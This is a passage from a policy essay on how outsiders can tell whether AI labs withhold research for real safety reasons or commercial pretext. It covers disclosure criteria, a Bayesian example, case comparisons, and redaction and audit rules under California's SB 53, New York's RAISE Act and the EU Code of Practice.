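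Brundage and colleagues called for further study but did not propose a procedure. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) went further and made six recommendations for researchers, their managers and publishers. It acknowledged that genuine concern about harm is hard to distinguish from an effort to protect valuable technology, and suggested that papers disclose any edits a company had made to them. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University gives the most detailed procedure in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). The procedure is meant for research that makes claims about safety, but much of it would suit other findings too.

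Published proposals support six of the criteria below. Two more, equal treatment and willingness to give something up, are inferred from the counterfactual test for pretext, which is to ask what a lab would have done if it had seen no danger.

### A specific harm

A claim that publication "could be dangerous" is too vague to check. Navaie would require a lab to state who could misuse the withheld material, how, and on what scale, and then to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework adds questions such as whether those people could get the information elsewhere and whether they could use it. Specific answers let outsiders notice when a lab's stated reason doesn't fit the material it withheld.

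Partnership on AI advises researchers to focus on what their own work makes possible, because the risks of a whole field apply to every paper in it. It also wants them to report how much computing power they used, partly because this indicates who else could train a similar model. If a lab warns that criminals could copy its method but won't say how much computing power the method needs, it is hiding a fact that outsiders need in order to check the warning.

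A firm can easily invent a specific harm, since almost any general method could be misused. It might also discuss minor risks at length to distract from those in its main business, a trick that Partnership on AI anticipates. But a sincere lab may have good reason to be vague, because a detailed list of misuses could guide an attacker. It could give reviewers the full list and publish a redacted version.

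### No more secrecy than the harm requires

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of disclosure before choosing one, and Navaie arranges the options on a four-step ladder:

| Level | What the lab releases |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code, the results and, where the law allows, the data |
| 1 | The same, with dangerous details redacted and the reason recorded |
| 2 | The sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders |
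| 3 | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material later |

Secrecy beyond what is needed to prevent the stated harm requires another explanation, and the most likely one is often profit. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) gives a good example of a narrow restriction. It recommends that researchers generally share what they learn, but that a team that believes it has built a conscious system should not publish the full technical details, because people who might mistreat such a system could copy it.

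A firm could fake restraint by publishing a long report that leaves out everything useful, or by insisting that it can't separate the harmless parts from the dangerous ones. Navaie's ladder covers both dangerous information and commercial secrets, so the level alone doesn't show which of the two a lab is protecting. A lab could fix this by giving a reason for each redaction.

### An end date or condition

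Under Navaie's procedure, every restriction has a date or condition for reconsidering it. If the restriction continues after that, critics can demand a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. These reviews help detect commercial secrecy because a finding often becomes less dangerous once defenders have acted, but may still be valuable to rivals.

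How long a delay is justified depends on the defence it allows time for. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI had delayed for several months, when security researchers often wait only about a month. But security researchers are waiting for a software patch, and no patch could prepare the public for convincing fake text.

A firm with commercial motives can still appear to meet this criterion by naming a condition that nobody can test, such as "when society is ready", or a date that suits its business. Six months may be long enough to use a method in its next product and move on. A missing date is only weak evidence of pretext, because some information, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, may never be safe to publish.

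### Sharing with vetted researchers or rivals

A lab that fears criminals will misuse a finding has little safety reason to hide it from people who are very unlikely to help criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggested sharing some results among organizations that meet set standards of security and ethics. For example, trusted groups could use research on AI hacking tools to find flaws before criminals do. Partnership on AI and Navaie also recommend controlled access for vetted people.

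Sharing a withheld method with a competitor is much better evidence of a principled motive than sharing it with a customer, since a lab that cared only about its lead wouldn't share with competitors. But refusing to share with competitors isn't always suspicious. If the stated harm is that publication would speed up a dangerous race, the lab should keep the method from competitors in particular.

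The easiest way to fake openness is to choose friendly researchers and make them sign agreements not to publish anything critical. A firm could also let researchers use a model while telling them nothing about how it works. They could then confirm the danger but not judge whether the firm needed to keep the model's training secret.

### Outside review

Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to govern these decisions. Partnership on AI later recommended that publishers send risky papers to a diverse group of experts, separate from the reviewers who judge scientific merit. It also warned against relying only on the risks researchers disclose in their papers, since this would reward them for hiding the worst ones.

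Navaie would have a committee decide on each restriction. Its members would be the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. They would sign a public record of the kinds of material withheld, the level of restriction and the date for reconsidering the decision. Because the members are named, their reputations are at stake and critics know whom to challenge.

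Outside reviewers can catch an exaggerated danger or an unnecessary redaction, but the company may choose the reviewers and control what they see. Navaie's rules contain a possible loophole, because a company may use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary. The more serious safety claims still require a named external reviewer.

Government review avoids some of these problems because officials have no product to protect, but it can also be secret. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Such a review may restrain a lab, but it can't reassure the public if its conclusions are secret.

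### Rules fixed in advance

If a lab decides what counts as dangerous before it makes a discovery, it has less chance to invent a danger after seeing what the discovery is worth. Partnership on AI suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels laboratories use for microbes. For instance, research that makes some activity vastly easier to do on a large scale might belong at a higher level.

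A vague rule offers little protection against pretext. In a 2019 policy that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, Google listed the factors it considered before sharing research, including the scale of the benefits and risks, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the harm. The factors are sensible, but Google could have used them to justify almost any decision. A firm can also write a precise rule that happens to cover its most valuable work, or rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient. And if stricter rules apply to major advances, researchers may play down what they have achieved.

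### Equal treatment

Equal treatment means that a lab handles two equally dangerous results the same way, even if only one would help its rivals. This criterion is an inference, not one of the published proposals described here. It comes closest to the counterfactual test because it compares decisions where the danger is the same but the profit differs.

It is also hard to apply. Outsiders rarely know enough about two secret results to judge whether they are equally dangerous, and a lab can choose which comparisons to publicize. Navaie's public record of restrictions would help, especially alongside another measure from the same code, a lottery that selects some safety claims for independent checking. If auditors also used the lottery to choose which restrictions to check, a lab couldn't steer them towards its most defensible decisions.

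### Willingness to bear a cost

If secrecy costs a lab money, profit is a poor explanation for it. By this test, Anthropic's six-week delay of a frontier model is better evidence of sincerity than an unpublished paper. This test also relies on inference.

A limited release can cost a lab less than it appears to, because the lab may be short of computing power or may benefit from the publicity. The lab's own claim of sacrifice is therefore weak evidence unless someone can check its financial records.

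*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should make labs meet a standard of evidence or accept narrower claims. A lab with results too dangerous to show could still keep them secret, but it would have to give up some of the credit. This would slightly discourage secrecy, although the proposal isn't meant as a test of motive. The paper acknowledges a real risk that labs would publish elsewhere instead.

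### When safety and profit favour different decisions

The last two criteria work because they test cases where safety and profit would lead to different decisions. The table sorts research results by whether they are hazardous and whether they would help rivals.

| | Valuable to rivals | Worthless to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Both motives favour secrecy. Example: a training method that makes models much better at hacking | Only safety favours secrecy. Example: a poison recipe that a model produced in a test |
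| Harmless | Only profit favours secrecy. Example: a cheaper way to run a chatbot | Neither motive favours secrecy. Example: a minor correction to an old paper |

When a lab withholds a result that is both hazardous and commercially valuable, outsiders learn almost nothing about its motive. Many of the most important findings are both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that labs increasingly leave their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and that governments and developers may need to restrict such insights to prevent misuse.

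Models that can greatly speed up AI research are another example, because a lab that kept one to itself could truthfully give either a commercial or a security reason. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many researchers expected labs to keep these models for their own use. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six interviews, researchers mentioned the risk that the abilities would spread.

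Withholding a poison recipe is better evidence of a safety motive than withholding a commercially valuable result, because rivals have no use for the recipe. It isn't proof, since a selfish lab might also withhold the recipe to avoid a scandal. The clearest sign of pretext is a lab's claim that a harmless and valuable result is dangerous. A lab that openly says it is keeping a cheaper chatbot method from competitors is not using a pretext.

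### How much each case should change an outsider's mind

An invented example shows how much more some decisions reveal than others. Suppose a lab cites safety when it withholds results, and an outsider thinks it equally likely that the real reason is safety or something else. The lab then withholds three results. After each decision, the outsider estimates how likely it was under each explanation and updates using Bayes' rule.

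| Result the lab withholds | Probability if safety decides | Probability if it doesn't | Belief that safety decides, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous and valuable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Hazardous and worthless to rivals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Harmless and valuable, with a safety label | 0.1 | 0.5 | 44% |

The first decision changes nothing, because both kinds of lab would make it. For the second, the calculation is

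(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The third calculation starts from this new belief of 80%:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44.

The 0.1 allows for honest mistakes about danger. If the outsider had started at even odds and seen only the third decision, their belief in the lab's sincerity would have fallen to 17%.

The answers depend heavily on the outsider's estimates. A lab that knows people are watching might withhold dangerous results that have no commercial value just to look principled. If this raised the estimate of 0.2 to 0.6, the second decision would increase the outsider's belief to only 57%.

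Uncertainty about the danger matters just as much. Suppose the outsider thinks the third result is equally likely to be hazardous or harmless. The probability that the lab would withhold it is then halfway between the figures in the first and third rows, which is 0.5 if safety decides and 0.7 if it doesn't. The outsider's belief that safety decides falls only from 80% to 74%. A lab that prevents outsiders from assessing the danger therefore also makes a pretext harder to detect.

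Repeated decisions can also mislead. If ten similar restrictions all came from one company policy, an outsider who treated each as independent evidence would count the same evidence ten times.

### The criteria applied to four cases

The table applies the criteria to the GPT-4 report, the limited release of Mythos Preview, the cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret in December 2026, and DeepMind's embargo on some of its papers.

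| Criterion | GPT-4 report | Mythos Preview | Cryptography findings | DeepMind's embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | No | Yes, writing exploits | Partly | None claimed |
| No more secrecy than required | No | Mostly | Unclear | No stated harm to compare it with |
| End date or condition | None | Better safeguards, but no date | None for publication | Six months |
| Vetted sharing | Promised | Yes, with chosen partners | Yes, with the government and some companies | None reported |
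| Outside review | Promised | Yes, of the danger | By the government, in private | None reported |
| Rules fixed in advance | No | No | None cited | Yes, for commercial reasons |
| Equal treatment (inference) | No | Mixed | Some evidence from Anthropic | No |
| Bearing a cost (inference) | None visible | Probably some lost sales | Possibly, through a reported pause | Mostly borne by researchers |

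The GPT-4 report and DeepMind's embargo are useful tests of the criteria, because insiders said competition was the main reason for withholding in both cases. The GPT-4 report does badly on almost every criterion, although OpenAI promised to give further details to outsiders who could advise it on balancing secrecy and openness.

In Navaie's own test of eight well-known papers, the GPT-4 report scored zero out of two for transparency. A paper that withholds information can still earn full marks if it lists what is withheld, justifies the decision, offers a route to access and states when that decision will be reconsidered. However, one person did most of the scoring, and nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable.

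DeepMind's embargo has an end date and a fixed rule, so it meets two of the criteria even though its purpose was commercial. Meeting them can therefore show that a policy is orderly without showing that it is about safety. The embargo isn't a pretext, though, because DeepMind did not defend it as a safety measure. According to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post based on press reports, DeepMind argues that the new process helps researchers by making things clear early on.

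Mythos Preview meets these criteria best, because Anthropic named a harm that outside testers largely confirmed, gave defenders access, and didn't claim that the training details it withheld would help hackers. The weakest point is that no existing rule required the restriction.

The cryptography findings are the hardest to judge because they are probably both hazardous and valuable. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat...’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind them. Without these details, people online feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

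The companies may not have chosen this vagueness alone. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei adds that the labs had reported their progress to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models.

The best evidence on equal treatment is that Anthropic published its harmless cryptographic results in July and November but withheld the dangerous ones. But a company interested only in profit might have done the same, since the published results were good advertising. A better test would be a harmless result that revealed a valuable method for making such discoveries. If Anthropic or OpenAI published one, or admitted to withholding one for commercial reasons, outsiders would have more reason to believe its warnings about dangerous results.

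## Laws and audits that require reasons for withholding

Most criteria for judging a lab's secrecy depend on what the lab chooses to reveal. A law can compel some of that disclosure without making the secret public. It can require a company to say what kind of information it removed from a document and why, while an official or auditor reads the full version in confidence. California and the European Union already have such rules for safety documents, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

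### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for and manages *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models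 it uses internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Under the law's version of the marginal-risk test, a model's output doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

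A developer may redact these documents only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the removed text for five years. For example, it could say that it removed two paragraphs about a way past its safeguards because it hasn't fixed the flaw yet. But the duty to explain applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can say less if it thinks even a description would be dangerous.

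The law lists trade secrets as a separate ground for withholding a passage, so a company doesn't have to invent a danger to protect a product. But it may still prefer to cite public safety, which sounds better, and the law doesn't require it to rank its reasons if it gives several.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company falsely claimed that a passage would help someone build a biological weapon, the state could perhaps sue. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it wouldn't apply to claims by employees who had honestly persuaded themselves, on plausible evidence, that a danger existed.

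Only the state's Attorney General can sue for violations of SB 53, so a researcher or journalist who doubts a redaction can't take the company to court under this law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't expressly let the Attorney General demand the unredacted text, though a lawsuit might reveal it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

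Employees may be the best check on a dishonest redaction, since they can know what was removed and the real reason. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. This is the same counterfactual test as in the employment cases, and SB 53 requires the company to meet it with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard.

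### How the law answers objections about trade secrets and security

In SB 53, California's legislature credited an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with recommending "sound principles" for AI policy. The law addresses objections about trade secrets and security by giving the public and the state different amounts of information. Developers publish frameworks and summaries, and normally every three months they send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to staff who need the confidential summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests.

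Martinez objects in a law review article that developers may redact only the documents they publish, which could expose trade secrets in other material. Developers also hold confidential information belonging to their business partners. The exemption from public-records requests partly addresses this objection, but the state may still pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature or other agencies. It must "strongly consider" trade secrets before doing so, but it doesn't have to withhold them.

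### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Developers in New York will also have to justify redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

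New York's law differs from SB 53 mainly in creating a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad power to make and enforce rules. The department might therefore be able to specify how detailed a justification must be, whereas SB 53 gives no agency a similar power over redactions. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

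The final version also dropped a useful provision of the original act, which let the Attorney General see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers will send their reports to the new office instead.

In Europe, officials see much more information about advanced AI models than the public does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, offers a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, "without redactions, unless they are required by national security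 laws".

In the Model Report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and include all test results relevant to them. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones.

The code even covers some capability research. A Model Report should contain information about important changes in the risks. The code's examples include a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability, and a description of *scaling laws* (the relationships between a model's performance and factors such as its size) if they suggest new ways to improve models. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the architecture. Companies usually treat such information as a trade secret, and the code lets them keep it from the public but still allows officials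 to examine it.

The public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require the company to tell readers what it removed or why.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
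| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use, as a voluntary way to meet binding rules |
| What the public gets | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | Summaries, if needed to manage risk |
| Must the company explain removals to readers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What officials get | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | A full Model Report |
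| How long the company keeps its records | Five years | Five years | Ten years |
| Main overseer | Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |

The code also gives outside evaluators some control over publication. Unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought where one is available. If the evaluators follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses and don't misuse their access, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing. It can delay their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This limit resembles the deadline in coordinated disclosure.

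### Has federal law displaced the state rules?

By early December 2026, Congress had not replaced the state laws with a national standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". But an executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 ceases to apply only where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

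Members of Congress have proposed going further. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development but require audits of the leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive the election but considers a federal standard possible.

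The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How companies have used redactions so far

There is little public evidence, and the clearest examples come from Anthropic. Its risk report on Mythos Preview comes close to what SB 53 requires because it gives reasons for its redactions. Its August report is less helpful because it doesn't identify the security controls whose caveats Anthropic removed. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a description this general is enough.

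METR has seen the passages that Anthropic removed from one of its own reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. SB 53 didn't require this access. It requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but not to involve any.

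### What a confidential audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly check labs' safety and security claims using non-public information. It argues that publication alone can't give the public good reason to trust a lab, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

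Depending on the audit, the auditors could examine not only the finished product but also the model's internal workings, its training, the lab's use of computing power, risk assessments, decision logs and meeting notes. They could also interview staff and test versions of the model that lack safeguards. To protect secrets, auditors might work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices, and only some of the team might see the most sensitive material. Software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side exposing its secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

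The proposal defines four levels of assurance, each requiring auditors to take less on trust.

| Level | What the audit would do | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the system but largely accept the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Draw conclusions mainly from direct evidence | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
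| 3 | Monitor all the company's relevant activities for years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Look for deliberate cheating by a well-funded company | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for selective reporting, because a level 2 audit could detect a lab that published only its favourable test results, as drug companies did with antidepressant trials.

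The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a standard summary of what the auditors examined, how certain they were and what they concluded. If the company wrote its own summary, the auditor would state whether it was fair. An arbitrator or a standards body, rather than the company, would settle disputes about redactions.

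If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should also draw an *adverse inference*, meaning that they treat the refusal as evidence against the company. In *Reynolds*, by contrast, the Air Force withheld the accident report from the judge and still won. An adverse inference wouldn't force a lab to reveal a dangerous secret, but it would make unexplained secrecy less useful to the lab.

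An auditor with this access could check a lab's reasons for withholding research as well as the safety of its models. Suppose the decision log showed that a product team asked in March for a paper to stay secret, and that nobody mentioned misuse until a journalist asked about it in June. Without revealing anything in the paper, the auditor could report that the safety reason came after the decision. An internal record served the same purpose when it exposed the origins of the census citizenship question.

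### Who pays the auditors

A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose making payment independent of the findings, but acknowledge that an auditor might still soften a report to keep a client. They therefore want lead auditors to own no direct stake in the company they audit. They also want people who move between labs and auditing firms to wait before working on related audits, and auditing firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their income.

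That last rule is hard to apply to an industry with so few companies. Other professions have limited the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. An auditing firm whose only income was equal fees from five labs would get 20% from each. The firm could take on other work, but few experts understand frontier models well enough to do these audits, and many of them own shares in the labs.

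Brundage and colleagues prefer to remove the financial link between auditors and the companies they audit, and wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay them. They also suggest a body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

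### Disclosing what labs do with their own models

Outsiders know least about the models that labs use for their own research. Before the public knows a model exists, a lab might use it to write code, produce training data or test its successor. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They suggest a high-level report for the public and a detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators, updated every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

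Their proposal varies the amount of secrecy with the kind of information. A lab can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without helping anyone defeat that training. Details of a monitoring system are riskier to publish. Disclosing how much computing power goes to automated research could prompt rivals to speed up, so the lab could publish a rough proportion or give a regulator the exact figure in confidence. The lab could also wait to say which public models an internal model is related to, since this might reveal a coming product.

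Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that evaluators could keep reviews confidential to protect a company's reputation, which might make the company more willing to look for problems. That benefit is real, but SB 53 doesn't list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, and the public may need to know about the weaknesses that would embarrass a lab. A reasonable compromise would give the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator discloses it.

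They also think companies have only weak incentives to mislead regulators, because later evidence could contradict their written reports. This deterrent works only if someone eventually finds the evidence. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the lab's models and systems, which is why disclosure rules need audits.

### Where the rules are weak

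The grounds for redaction are broad, since almost any useful method can be a trade secret. No official approves each redaction before publication, whereas the European Medicines Agency does so for drug trials. Redactions must be "necessary", but the maximum penalty under SB 53 for removing too much is $1 million per violation. This is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company might rather risk the fine than reveal a valuable method.

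Regulators also need people who can judge the explanations. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They added that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A full Model Report is of little use if nobody has time to read it. New York plans to charge large developers for the cost of its office. This is safer than letting developers pay an auditor they chose, because they can't take their money elsewhere if the regulator is strict.

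Government reviewers may have their own reasons for secrecy. SB 53 allows companies to redact text for national security reasons, and the EU code allows them to withhold text even from the AI Office if national security law requires it. If an agency wanted to exploit a weakness and a lab wanted to protect its methods, both would favour secrecy, and the lab could truthfully say that the government had asked for it. Review by several bodies with different interests would make this harder to hide, but only if they could all see the material.

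The rules also cover safety documents much better than research. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish training methods or discoveries, so they don't have to explain why they withhold them. The law would not have made OpenAI reveal GPT-4's size or DeepMind justify its embargo. The European code goes further by asking for summaries of important new architectures, but a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. The cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret came from unreleased models. California's confidential summaries might mention the danger such models pose inside a lab, but they don't have to describe what the models discovered.

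Lawmakers could extend the duty to give reasons without forcing anyone to publish. They could require large developers to keep a confidential version of Navaie's record of restrictions, covering all research they withhold on safety grounds, and let auditors check a random sample of entries against the labs' internal records. A lab wouldn't need to record a harmless method it withheld to protect its profits, as long as it was open about that reason and didn't call the method dangerous.
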